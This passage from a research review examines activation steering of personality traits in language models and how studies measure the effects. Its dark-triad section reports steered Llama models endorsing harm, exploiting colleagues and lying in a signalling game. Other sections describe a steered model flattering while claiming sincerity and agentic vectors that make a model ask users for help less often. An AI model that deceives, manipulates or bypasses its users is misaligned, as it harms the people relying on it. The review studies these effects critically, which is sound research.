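The studies tried different ranges of steering coefficients, which have no common unit. Bas and Novak used 1 to 20, and Bhandari and colleagues settled on 4 to 12. For emotion vectors scaled to length 1, Banayeeanzade and colleagues needed 3 to 9 on Llama-3.1-70B but 1,000 to 1,800 on Gemma-3-4B. Testing Gemma only in the Llama range would therefore lead to the false conclusion that steering has no effect.

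Layer choice matters as much. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues added one kind of emotion vector to all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the target emotion appeared in 69.9% of texts and fluency was 1.6. When they added it only to layers 16 and 17, the emotion appeared in 74.5% of texts and fluency was 4.3.

Bhandari and colleagues divide the steering between two layers. A layer tested in advance for the trait gets 80% of the strength, and the layer that reacts most to the current prompt gets the other 20%. Using either layer alone gave a smaller gap between high and low scores. *FATE-5* instead adds the vector to every layer in the middle half of the network. It presents this as the method of Feng and colleagues, although they compare opposite personas, average over the response and look for the most effective layer. The poor naturalness is therefore weak evidence about Feng and colleagues' own vectors.

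Longer outputs give steering more chances to go wrong. A model writing a one-sentence reply has little room to start repeating itself. In a ten-turn conversation, both agents are steered and each reads the other's recent remarks, so one strange turn can lead to another. The same vector could therefore get very different fluency scores on the two tests.

Finally, some prompts encourage the model to express the trait. The *FATE-5* topics for extraversion are making friends and social events, and the persona-vector pipeline also generates questions meant to bring out a trait. On Llama-3-8B, Bhandari and colleagues measured the gap at 2.64 points on interview questions about personality but only about 2.1 on everyday situations. Frising and Balcells saw little effect on open-ended writing, but they did not score it.

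### Trait talk and trait-consistent writing

One TRAIT prompt invites extraversion directly. The user is at a party, sees a colleague called Giana standing alone with a drink, and asks how to approach her. In another prompt, written to test neuroticism, the user is about to leave for an important meeting and has lost their keys, with no mention of socializing.

The question about Giana already offers a sociable option, since almost any answer involves talking to someone. For the question about the keys, a sociable reply has to bring other people in, perhaps by suggesting that the user ask a neighbour to help look or call a colleague for a lift. A steered model could also say that it loves meeting people and then recommend checking the coat pockets. Saying that it loves meeting people is trait talk, meaning words that name or claim the trait. Suggesting that the user ask a neighbour is trait-consistent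 writing, because an extravert might suggest the same thing.

Trait vocabulary is easy to confuse with trait behavior. Banayeeanzade and colleagues print three replies to the Giana prompt. Without steering, the model suggests a friendly smile and supplies a greeting that asks how she has been. With high extraversion, it suggests a friendly smile and a hello, which it says will "show your enthusiasm for reconnecting with her". The steered reply contains the word "enthusiasm", but the unsteered reply offers a better way to start a conversation. Steering toward low extraversion does change the suggested behavior, since the model recommends waiting for Giana to speak first.

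Their neuroticism example is stranger because steering in either direction leads the model to advise waiting. A user who is anxious about their career asks whether to start learning a language despite the stress. The model steered towards neuroticism calls this stressful and suggests dealing with the stress first. The model steered away from neuroticism calls it "rewarding and empowering" but also suggests waiting until the user feels more stable. The unsteered model recommends going ahead.

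*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) gives a similar example with an SAE feature for extraversion. At the highest setting, the model writes that it would be "full of energy and enthusiasm" and bring a lively atmosphere wherever it goes, but it names no specific action. With the feature turned halfway down, it writes that it would share a joke or a riddle. The paper counts the responses as evidence of strong steering because their tone is livelier at higher settings. A reader judging only the proposed actions might rank the joke as more sociable.

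These examples show that steering can change the tone without changing the conduct, which is a problem if the judge scores mainly on tone. Because they are single examples, they can't establish how often this happens.

### What an LLM judge measures

Model judges often agree well with people. In Feng and colleagues' check against human experts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the experts as well as GPT-4.1-mini did, so the agreement does not depend on one company's model. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), four annotators rated replies to scenarios without knowing which trait the prompt had asked for. They saw a clear trait in 79% of the replies, so the personality the judge detected was generally visible to people too.

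Some of these checks are easier than they sound. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their judge with people on pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs shows that the judge can distinguish a very evil text from a harmless one, but not that it can detect a modest steering effect.

An LLM judge can also rank texts correctly but give them the wrong scores. In *FATE-5*, human and LLM ratings of naturalness correlated at 0.84 across 50 conversations. People gave the prompted conversations an average of 74.4, but the LLM judges gave a larger set of prompted conversations an average of 39.4. In the emotion experiments of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, five of the authors compared pairs of texts and ranked the methods much as GPT-4o did, but with smaller gaps between the methods.

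A more basic difficulty is that people notice trait talk too. The raters in *FATE-5* saw descriptions such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic", and a speaker who keeps mentioning energy fits that description. Agreement between people and judges shows that both see the trait in the text, but not whether they found it in the speaker's words or conduct. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats judge scores as estimates of perceived personality, a sensible reading of all the scores in these studies.

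Judges also have biases. In Contreras's data, judges agreed with models' self-reports more than people did on one scale, but their verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people. If steering towards extraversion makes replies longer, a judge might score the length as talkativeness. Bas and Novak warn that their judge may favour exaggerated replies over subtle ones because the trait is easier to detect in them.

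In the persona-vector pipeline, one language model writes both the instructions that elicit the trait and the guide for scoring it. If that model associates extraversion with constantly talking about one's energy, this stereotype can affect both the vector, through the instructions, and the score, through the guide. The steered model will then match the guide very well. Using a judge model from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it, because both models were trained on similar text and may share the stereotype.

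Banayeeanzade and colleagues take two useful precautions. They show their judge a high-scoring and a low-scoring sample reply, and in the example they print, both describe actions. For openness at a country fair, the high-scoring reply is to visit each artist's booth and the low-scoring one is to go to the best food stalls first. They also score essays with a classifier trained on human writing instead of an LLM judge, but on new essays it identified the writers' traits correctly only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) combines text similarity, LLM classification and human judgement. That protects against the quirks of any one scorer, but trait words could influence all three.

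### Separating "I love meeting people" from a sociable reply

A study could start by testing the judge on replies that the researchers write themselves. They would vary trait talk and conduct separately and ask for an extraversion score from 1 to 5. For the lost keys, the results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Reply | Trait talk | Sociable conduct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check your coat pockets. | No | No | 2.0 |
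| I love meeting people! Check your coat pockets. | Yes | No | 3.6 |
| Ask a neighbour to help you look. | No | Yes | 2.8 |
| I love meeting people! Ask a neighbour to help you look. | Yes | Yes | 4.3 |

Trait talk adds 1.6 points without the sociable suggestion and 1.5 with it, an average of 1.55. The sociable suggestion adds 0.8 points without trait talk and 0.7 with it, an average of 0.75. Talking about the trait therefore raises this judge's score about twice as much as acting on it. A vector that raises the extraversion score by 1.5 points might do no more than add a cheerful sentence about people.

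The researchers could then remove the self-descriptions from real steered and unsteered replies and score them again. If the difference disappears, it came mostly from the model describing its own traits. Raters who do not know which replies were steered could also answer specific questions about each one, such as whether it suggests contacting someone or proposes doing something with others that the user could do alone. The answers would depend much less on a general impression than a single extraversion score does. Comparing replies of similar length would keep word count from determining the result.

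The prompts need to vary too. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) tests steering towards refusal and honesty on prompts where the behaviour is relevant and on prompts where it is not, and steering should not change the answers to the second kind. A personality study could use questions about parties, problems like the lost keys, and factual questions such as how many grams are in a kilogram. Steering towards extraversion should affect the advice about the party and perhaps the advice about the keys. If it also makes the answer about grams sound excited, the vector has changed the tone everywhere, and the change in the party advice is weaker evidence that it steers extraversion.

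For extraversion, researchers cannot dismiss all cheerful language as trait talk, because being talkative and energetic is part of the trait. In a conversation, though, they can distinguish claims about oneself from attention to the other person. They could pair the steered model with an unsteered partner and count how often the steered model asks a question, follows up on something the partner said or suggests doing something together. A model that spends ten turns explaining how much it loves people would score high on trait talk but could score close to zero on all three counts.

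## Steering scored on decisions, including the dark triad

Decision-based tests score what a model chooses, such as which option it picks or how much money it gives away, so cheerful wording cannot raise the score. But researchers call very different tests "behavioural", and some of them work almost exactly like a personality questionnaire.

### When a test measures behaviour

Psychologists distinguish self-reports, ratings by observers, and records of what someone does across many situations. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to language models. A model's questionnaire answers are self-reports, an LLM judge's extraversion score is best seen as an observer's rating, and only a record of the model's own choices and actions is behavioural.

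For a steered model, a behavioural test should meet five requirements:

- The model chooses or acts, instead of rating how likely it would be to act.
- The score depends on the act and not on the explanation that comes with it.
- The choice has consequences within the task, such as a payoff, or determines what the user receives.
- Neither the prompt nor the examples behind the vector give away which answer counts as high in the trait.
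- The answers change when the stakes change, and at least one intervention moves the score. Otherwise a null result means nothing.

A prompt can easily give away a test's answer by accident. *IDEEA* (2026) tests a steering method on the dictator game, in which a player divides money with someone who has no say. It compares steering with a prompt to imagine being "a competitive person" and a stronger prompt to prioritise "maximizing your relative advantage over the other player". The stronger prompt states the rule the test scores, so *IDEEA* treats its results as an artificial upper bound.

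### Dark-triad features in Llama 3.3 70B

Berg and Lulla made the most direct attempt to steer a model towards the dark triad and test its decisions. They contrasted dark and prosocial answers to 140 inventory items and identified three SAE features, labelled "Manipulation and control", "Disregard for societal expectations" and "Acting without consequences". For comparison, they searched the feature labels for trait words and took the top three results, which were three different features labelled "Threats", "Narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts".

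Berg and Lulla's earlier attempt with terse agree/disagree answers gave no usable contrast, and a related study suggests a reason. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on items from the same four questionnaires. Half the dark answers in their data are "strongly agree" and half are "strongly disagree", and the prosocial answer to each item is the opposite of the dark one. If Berg and Lulla used similar data, both sides of the terse contrast contained the same words equally often, so averaging would have left very little difference between them.

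Berg and Lulla ran each condition five times. The tests included the Short Dark Triad, twelve vignettes about everyday situations, and ten moral dilemmas in two versions. The harm serves a minor purpose in one version and a serious purpose in the other. For example, in one dilemma the model can travel back in time to kill a petty criminal in the first version and Hitler in the second. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as endorsing the harm.

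| Condition | Short Dark Triad | Vignettes | Harm endorsed, minor / serious purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% / 20% |
| Contrast features, strength 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.60 | 18% / 40% |
| Contrast features, strength 0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% / 50% |
| Contrast features, strength −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% / 36% |
| Label-searched features, strength 0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% / 56% |
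| Persona prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% / 50% |

Berg and Lulla conclude that the contrast features change the model's behaviour, while the label-searched features change only its self-reports. They base this on the vignettes, which they call a behavioural decision task. But the vignettes involve hypothetical choices, which fall somewhere between self-report and behaviour. The system prompt made them more like self-report, because in every condition it presented the task as a personality questionnaire to be answered with one digit from 1 to 5.

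Four of the twelve items also account for about three quarters of the change. The scores for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work both rose from 2.0 to 4.0. The score for letting a profitable misunderstanding stand rose from 2.0 to 3.6, and the score for retaliating against a public insult rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Together these four items gained 7.0 points, out of a total of 9.2 points (an average rise of 0.77 over twelve items).

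### Effect sizes above 10

The study's headline figure for the vignettes is an effect size of 10.62. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. Here the calculation is roughly

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The 0.073 is the variation between five runs of one model on the same twelve vignettes. It measures the randomness of the model's sampling, which researchers can set as low as they like. Less randomness would make the runs more alike and increase d, even if steering had the same effect on the answers. The persona prompt reached a d of 107 because its five runs gave nearly the same score.

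Steering moved the average by 0.77 on a scale with a range of 4, and the persona prompt moved it by 3.45. We can't predict from either figure what would happen on twelve different vignettes, because that depends on how much results vary between vignettes rather than between repeated runs.

Berg and Lulla also tested the three contrast features separately. Individually, the features raised the vignette score by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32. Together they raised it by 0.77, which is more than any single feature did but less than the sum of 0.85. Berg and Lulla nevertheless describe the combined effect as larger than the sum and take this as a sign that the features reinforce one another. A few items, such as the profitable misunderstanding, did move mainly when all three features were active, but the features must have overlapped or interfered on the remaining items to produce the lower total.

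### Contrast features against label-searched features

Berg and Lulla compared the two ways of finding features using settings chosen for only one of them. They picked three features at strength 0.4 by testing the contrast features on the same inventory and vignettes they report results on, then applied those settings to the label-searched features. Different SAE features can need different strengths, so the label-searched ones might have changed the vignette answers at another setting.

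The moral dilemmas do not fit the conclusion either. Features found by searching labels raised endorsement of harm to 46% and 56%, about as much as the contrast features did. If the dilemmas count as decisions, these features do change decisions. Berg and Lulla omit the dilemmas from their list of instruments that separate the two methods.

However, the dilemmas may not measure dark-triad traits. Endorsement of harm also rose when Berg and Lulla turned the contrast features down, although this should have made the model kinder. Perhaps any disturbance of this size makes Llama more willing to accept the harmful option. Steering with randomly chosen features would have tested this, but the study did not include it.

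### Empathy and negative steering

People high in the dark triad tend to recognise what others feel without sharing it. Berg and Lulla tested the model for this pattern with an empathy questionnaire. Cognitive empathy is the ability to read emotions, and affective dissonance is enjoyment of other people's suffering.

| Condition | Cognitive empathy | Prosocial empathy | Callousness | Affective dissonance |
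|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.92 | 5.00 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Contrast features, 0.4 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.73 | 2.33 |
| Contrast features, −0.4 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 2.10 | 1.17 |
| Label-searched features, 0.4 | 3.80 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.93 |
| Persona prompt | 4.27 | 1.83 | 5.00 | 4.42 |

With the contrast features, callousness rose almost five times as much as cognitive empathy fell, so the model's self-description changed in the uneven way that the human findings suggest. Berg and Lulla call cognitive empathy intact, but on their own measure it fell by 0.42, an effect size (d) of about 10, which is nearly the same as the headline effect on the vignettes. The drop is small on the scale, and d is again huge because the runs varied so little.

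The label-searched features produced the highest possible score for caring about others but also a middling score for disregarding them. A stronger tendency to agree with every statement would have this effect if agreement counts as caring on one set of items and as callous on the other. It would not explain why the contrast features lowered prosocial empathy from 5 to 4.

Negative steering had mixed results. Machiavellianism fell from 3.00 to 2.64 and psychopathy from 1.65 to 1.43, as intended. The vignette score could hardly improve, because the unsteered model was already close to the minimum of 1. But narcissism rose from about 3.0 to 3.5, callousness rose slightly, and the model endorsed harm more often, so turning these features down is not a reliable way to make the model more prosocial.

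### Exploitation without deception

The paper's title refers to its claim that steering made the model exploitative but no more deceptive. Berg and Lulla suggest that the two kinds of behaviour may depend on separate mechanisms, perhaps because safety training has protected honesty in particular. Their evidence comes from a game and a pair of vignettes.

In the game, the model sees the payoffs of two options for itself and another player. The other player does not know the payoffs and trusts the model's message about which option is better. In three of the six scenarios, the model gains by lying. Its answers were the same in every condition, even under the persona prompt, which told the model that it manipulates others for personal gain. A test whose results don't change under such an instruction may be unable to detect deception.

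The paper's checks strengthen this suspicion. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model sent the same message, apparently recommending option B regardless of who gained. Because its answers did not depend on the payoffs, they can't count as either lies or honest advice. When asked to explain itself, the model sometimes replied that an outcome was better for it even though its payoffs were the same for both options. The game therefore can't show whether steering affects deception.

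The vignettes are better evidence. Two of them involve deception, one by letting a colleague take the blame and the other by hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Both stayed at 1.00 under steering. Under the persona prompt, the two must have averaged at least 4, provided that all twelve answers were valid, because the twelve items averaged 4.83, for a total of 58, and the other ten can contribute at most 50. So scores on these items can change, but steering with the contrast features at this strength did not change them.

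Still, this result is based on only two items and depends on what counts as deception. The score for letting a profitable misunderstanding stand, which is deception by silence, rose by 1.6. In one of the moral dilemmas, steering made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Berg and Lulla class the first as exploitation and the second as a moral violation. If both counted as deception, the same data would show that steering increased some forms of deception but not others.

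Fine-tuning experiments by Lulla and colleagues also suggest that models are not generally immune to becoming more deceptive. The experiments used a similar game with three opportunities to lie and seven base models, including Llama 3.3 70B. After fine-tuning on the combined answers to the dark-trait questionnaires, the average number of lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44. These are averages across all seven models, so Llama 3.3 70B may have changed less.

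### Altruism and forgiveness in games with payoffs

Sun and Zhang come closer to a behavioural test. They built a persona-instructed vector for altruism by having Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under five altruistic and five self-interested instructions. The model then played six games with stated payoffs, giving its decision and a short justification in each. A second model extracted the amount or option from the reply, so the choice was scored separately.

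In the dictator game, the unsteered model gave away $15 of its $100 on average. With a steering coefficient of 3, it gave away as much as $55. Offers also rose in the ultimatum game, but there the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing, so even a selfish player might offer more. The dictator game carries no risk of rejection, so its result is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a trait vector can change a choice.

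Steering away from altruism worked poorly, possibly because the unsteered model was already fairly selfish. In the dictator and ultimatum games, giving fell slightly as the coefficient was lowered to −2, then rose again at more negative coefficients. The unsteered model's answers resembled those it gave under the self-interested instructions, both in the judge's ratings and in their activations along the vector.

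The altruistic instructions also come close to specifying the choice being tested. One is to emphasise helping others "even when it involves personal sacrifice", which almost describes generous play in the dictator game. In the risk-taking study by Kocielnik and colleagues, vectors from task instructions changed choices, while vectors from descriptions of a person did not. The altruism vector may work because it comes from instructions about what to do, not from a description of a person.

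A result from a technique other than activation steering suggests that broader traits can matter too. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) varies the strength of a personality trait and has the model share $100 with an anonymous coworker. The traits come from HEXACO, a six-factor alternative to the Big Five. The amount shared rose with two of the three traits tested, including honesty-humility, which tends to be low in people with dark-triad traits.

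Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector raised the judge's ratings but sometimes made the model's choices less forgiving. In one of the eight test situations, another player has taken more than their share, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Steering towards forgiveness made the model choose this punishment more readily. In the trust game, where the other player receives three times what the model sends and decides how much to return, the steered model recommended sending small amounts, around $30.

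The punishment result is better evidence of the model's character than the trust-game result, because sending money in the trust game is also an investment and can depend on what the model expects the other player to do. A model that forgives a cheat may still expect to lose any money it sends. Sun and Zhang found that vectors for the model's expectations of other players changed its predictions more than the altruism and forgiveness vectors did.

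### Choices in everyday situations

Liu and colleagues test far more situations, though without payoffs. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour taken from the subscales of five inventories. Conscientiousness is the only Big Five trait covered. None of the five is a dark-triad inventory, but the patterns for sincerity and fairness cover manipulation and cheating. A scenario might describe thirty jumbled spice jars and offer a choice between leaving them and sorting them alphabetically. The model makes its own choice, advises a user on daily life, recommends how to handle a task, or carries the task out.

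Liu and colleagues compared choices with self-reports by giving the same models 137 items from the original inventories and converting both scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The gap averaged 22.7 points and was at least 40 points in a fifth of the comparisons. The largest average gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices suggested.

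These gaps are hard to interpret because the two scores mean different things. If a model answers "agree" to every statement about being tidy, its self-report is 4 out of 5, which converts to 75. If it also chooses the tidy option in every scenario, its choices score 100, leaving a 25-point gap even though its choices match its answers. A correlation between self-reports and choices would be better evidence of a mismatch. Choices also varied across the four settings, with an average difference of 23.4 points between the highest and lowest for a given model and pattern.

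For steering, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a separate set of scenarios. Each contains an action and a reason for each end of a pattern, such as leaving things loose and imposing order. Liu and colleagues run these texts through the model they steer and average its activations over either the reasons or the actions. They call the resulting mean-difference vectors behavioural mode axes. This method is closest to a persona-instructed contrast, except that another model wrote the examples.

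Without steering, seven models chose the looser or riskier option in 21.3% of cases. Steering with the vectors from the reasons raised this to 82.7% in one direction and lowered it to 9.6% in the other, and only about 0.1% of answers were unreadable. Vectors from first-person situations also worked when the model gave advice or carried out a task, though over a somewhat smaller range.

Part of this effect may be unrelated to the intended pattern. The looser or riskier option was always option A, so a vector that favoured A would look successful. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for the intended pattern moved choices by 77.9 points, while random directions of the same length moved them by only 9.1 on average. But vectors for unrelated patterns, almost perpendicular to the intended one, moved choices by 42.8 points. In eight pairs the two vectors pointed slightly in opposite directions, which should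 have reversed the effect, but it reversed in only two. A general push towards option A, or towards whichever option is less careful, would explain this. Swapping the order of the options would help separate these two explanations.

The options also contain statements of preference. The option for leaving the spice jars includes "I like how the jars I use most naturally migrate to the front". A model that chooses it endorses a self-description as well as picking an action, which makes the test more like a personality inventory.

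The tasks are the most behavioural part of the study. In one, the model receives untidy notes from a meeting about a technical failure, chooses how to organise them, and then does the work. It sorts the notes into labelled sections when unsteered, but tends to work from them as they are when steered towards disorganisation. The score records only whether the reply announces choice A or B, not how the finished document differs.

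### Stated reasons and actual choices

A score based on the announced choice can be wrong, because steered models do not always do what they announce. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the task is to comment on a professor's paper while hoping for a recommendation letter. A model steered with a vector from the action texts announced that it would give honest feedback and then wrote "You're a genius", so its flattery was scored as sincerity.

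Reasons can also change while the choice stays the same. In a scenario about a group holiday, the unsteered model chose cafés over the museums the group had agreed on, giving a quiet afternoon as its reason. When steered with a vector for acting rashly when excited, it still chose the cafés but wrote of "raw, unbridled energy". Counting choices would show no effect of steering, even though an LLM judge would probably score the effect as large.

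In the economic games, moderate steering towards altruism shifted the model's reasons and choices in the same direction. Its dictator-game replies used the word "kind" 1.1 times on average at a coefficient of 3 and almost never without steering, and its gifts grew as well. Under negative steering, the reasons and choices no longer matched. At −3 the model argued more like a payoff maximiser, using the word "utility" 1.5 times per reply compared with 0.2 times without steering, but it gave slightly more than it did at −2. The main results of Berg and Lulla cannot be checked in this way because the model answered with single digits.

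Two vectors can lead to the same choice for different reasons, and those reasons may affect what the model does next. Liu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on a scenario with six bags of unsorted groceries. Both the vector from the reasons and the vector from the actions made it leave the bags unpacked. Its explanation was that this felt spontaneous and flexible under the reasons vector, and that it was "not really in the mood" under the actions vector. A model steered toward spontaneity might still finish a report on time, while one steered toward low motivation might not. A test that records only whether the groceries were unpacked would miss this difference.

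## Whether one trait can be moved without the others

Trait leakage occurs when a vector meant to change one trait also changes others. This matters because someone who wants a more outgoing model usually wants it to stay just as careful and honest. Studies of the Big Five all find some leakage, but their estimates range from a modest side effect to a change as large as the intended one.

### Orthogonalisation with two traits

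Researchers often start with the cosine between two trait vectors. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the extraversion vector is e = (1, 0) and the openness vector is o = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine is

1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

Steering one unit towards openness therefore also moves the activation 0.6 units along the extraversion vector. Orthogonalisation removes this overlap. The simplest method, Gram-Schmidt, keeps e and subtracts from o the part that lies along e:

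o′ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

After rescaling to length 1, the new openness vector is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to e. The order matters because this method changes only the second vector, which now has a cosine of 0.8 with its original. Symmetric orthonormalisation rotates both vectors away from each other by the same angle, here about 18 degrees, so each has a cosine of 0.95 with its original.

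The cosine describes only the vectors, but leakage also depends on how the later layers respond to them. Suppose those layers turn the two numbers, x and y, into behaviour as follows:

extraversion = 2x + y

openness = x + 2y

Adding (1, 0) raises extraversion by 2 and openness by 1, even though the two steering vectors are perpendicular. To raise extraversion alone, a researcher would have to add (2, −1), which raises it by 3 and leaves openness unchanged. The vector that raises only openness is (−1, 2). In this example, the two vectors that control the traits independently are far from orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.8.

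### Raw and orthogonalised Big Five vectors

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested orthogonalisation on Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They built trait vectors from Big5-Chat, found that the raw vectors overlapped substantially, and tried five ways of reducing the overlap. Symmetric orthonormalisation reduced every cosine between the vectors to almost zero. GPT-4o-mini rated the steered replies on all five traits from 1 to 5.

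The table shows their results averaged over the five vectors. Each figure is the difference between steering towards a trait and steering away from it, and leakage figures are absolute values.

| | Llama, raw | Llama, orthonormal | Ministral, raw | Ministral, orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the target trait | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest change in another trait | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

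Orthonormalising the trait vectors reduced the largest unintended effect on another trait by about 7% on Llama and 15% on Ministral, but that effect was still nearly as large as the intended one. On Llama, the orthonormal openness vector raised openness by 2.9 points, but it also raised extraversion by 3.0 and lowered neuroticism by 3.0.

It also seems to have reduced fluency. For openness on Llama, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering towards the trait and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering away from it. The figures for the raw vectors come from the group's earlier paper, so differences between the two sets of runs may explain some of the drop.

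After Gram-Schmidt, the extraversion and conscientiousness vectors worked backwards on Llama. Steering towards extraversion lowered it by 3.1 points. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the reversals to the order of the traits. But what remains of a vector after Gram-Schmidt never points against the original, so the order cannot reverse it. A more likely cause is their QR routine, since such routines can flip a vector's sign. If so, checking and correcting the signs would have fixed the problem.

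Some of the leakage may come from the test. Nearly all the figures for a given vector are multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth, matching the number of Big Five Inventory questions about that vector's own trait. Apparently the model answered only those questions, and the judge rated each answer for all five traits. The judge would then have to guess how agreeable the model is from an answer about its imagination, and an enthusiastic tone could raise several ratings. Asking the model separate questions about each trait would measure the leakage better.

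### Correlated movement in 13 models

Blas and colleagues measured leakage for the self-description vectors that they had compared with prompting. They raised the steering coefficient in equal steps from zero to its best value and scored the model's replies to situational questions for all five traits. For a target trait i and another trait j, M_ij is the correlation between their scores across these steps, averaged over steering towards and away from i. The leakage measure is

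λ = (1/5) Σᵢ [(1/4) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |M_ij|]

λ was 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-1.7B, 0.6 for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B. Blas and colleagues describe λ as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but it is based on correlations, which do not measure the size of a change. If extraversion rises from 2 to 5 and openness rises linearly with it, the correlation is 1 whether openness goes from 3.0 to 3.1 or from 2 to 5.

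The selection of data pushes λ up as well. Blas and colleagues use only scores for which a straight line explains at least 75% of the variation as α increases. A trait that merely fluctuates will usually fail this test, so the traits that leak least tend to drop out of the average. The scores that remain have a correlation with α of at least √0.75 ≈ 0.87 in size, and any two such series must correlate with each other by at least

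0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5

in size. A λ of 0.4 is possible only because correlations for steering towards and away can have opposite signs and partly cancel. So λ shows that traits often move together, but it cannot distinguish a trivial leak from a serious one.

When steering one trait also shifts others, the direction of those shifts is more informative. In the Big Two model of human personality, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism form a broader trait called stability, while extraversion and openness form one called plasticity. Blas and colleagues checked four pairs of traits in 13 language models. They counted a pair as a match only if its correlation had the predicted sign regardless of which trait they steered and in which direction.

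| Pair | Human pattern | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Rise together | 10 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Opposite | 9 of 13 |
| Extraversion and openness | Rise together | 4 of 13 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Opposite | 1 of 13 |

The models matched the human pattern in 24 of 52 cases (46.15%), and no model matched on all four pairs. Blas and colleagues conclude that the models' traits are organised differently from people's. But each match requires four correct signs, which independent coin tosses would produce only 1 time in 16 (about 6%). The models therefore resemble the human pattern on two pairs and mostly depart from it on the other two.

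### Training each probe on steered activations

Leakage becomes harder to handle when setting several traits at once, because each vector comes from the activations of an unsteered model. Once the first vector has changed the activations, the second acts on a state that was not in its training data.

In *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) propose Sequential Adaptive Steering to deal with this. They train a linear probe for the first trait on Big5-Chat and use its weights as a steering vector. They then train the second probe on a mixture of normal activations and activations already steered by the first vector at random strengths. The third probe is trained on activations steered by the first two vectors, and so on. Each probe is therefore trained to detect its trait however strongly the earlier vectors are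 applied.

The method was tested on Llama-3-8B with a profile of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a sharp rise in perplexity is a sign that the text is incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained probes | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
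| Sequentially trained probes | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The sequential probes moved all three traits further than the separately trained probes and damaged the text less. Their vectors also had much lower cosines with one another, whereas the separately trained vectors for extraversion and openness overlapped strongly. Lower cosines alone do not explain the improvement. When Hoppe and colleagues orthogonalized the separately trained vectors with Gram-Schmidt, perplexity at a coefficient of 1.0 was 17.15, compared with 17.10 without it. At 1.5, perplexity exceeded 83 with or without Gram-Schmidt but was only 18.65 with the sequential method. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from training on steered activations.

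This experiment shows that several traits can be moved at once, but not that one can be moved without affecting the others. Hoppe and colleagues describe the interference with other traits as minimal, but the model only wrote short self-descriptions in response to inventory statements, so the results are weak evidence of how it behaves in other tasks. The method also depends on the order of the traits, so adding a trait requires retraining the probes that come after it.

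Leakage also occurs outside activation steering. When Hoppe and colleagues merged three fine-tuned adapters (small sets of added weights) for the same profile, extraversion fell by 0.12 instead of rising, and conscientiousness, which they had not targeted, fell by 1.11.

### Five agentic traits with one shared effect

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found that steering with almost perpendicular vectors produced similar behaviour. Yap built vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference from prompts meant to bring out or suppress each trait. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B then worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help.

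The highest cosine between any two of the five vectors was 0.086, yet all five made the model ask for help less often. Even the deference vector did this, though it should have made the model ask more often. Yap concludes that all five mainly change a single disposition to act independently.

There is good evidence for three of the vectors. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors all made the model take more actions other than asking the user, with effect sizes between 0.62 and 1.00, but the kind of action differed. Under its best settings, the autonomy vector led the model to run code in 48% of tool calls, while the tool-use vector led it to search the web in 88%.

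The persistence and risk-taking vectors had the largest effects on Yap's autonomy score (1.29 each), but this result may come from the scoring. Yap counts a run as autonomous if the model never asks the user for help, so a model that does nothing gets full marks. Yap found that the two vectors mostly suppressed requests for help without replacing them with other actions.

The small cosines are also only weak evidence that the vectors have nothing in common. Yap took most of the vectors from different layers and warns that this makes their cosines hard to interpret. Two random directions in the model's 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size (1/√2048), so 0.086 is small but not negligible. If two vectors of length 1 share a component of length 0.3 and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is 0.3² = 0.09. A model that responds strongly to the shared component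 will behave similarly when steered with either vector.

### Curved persona space

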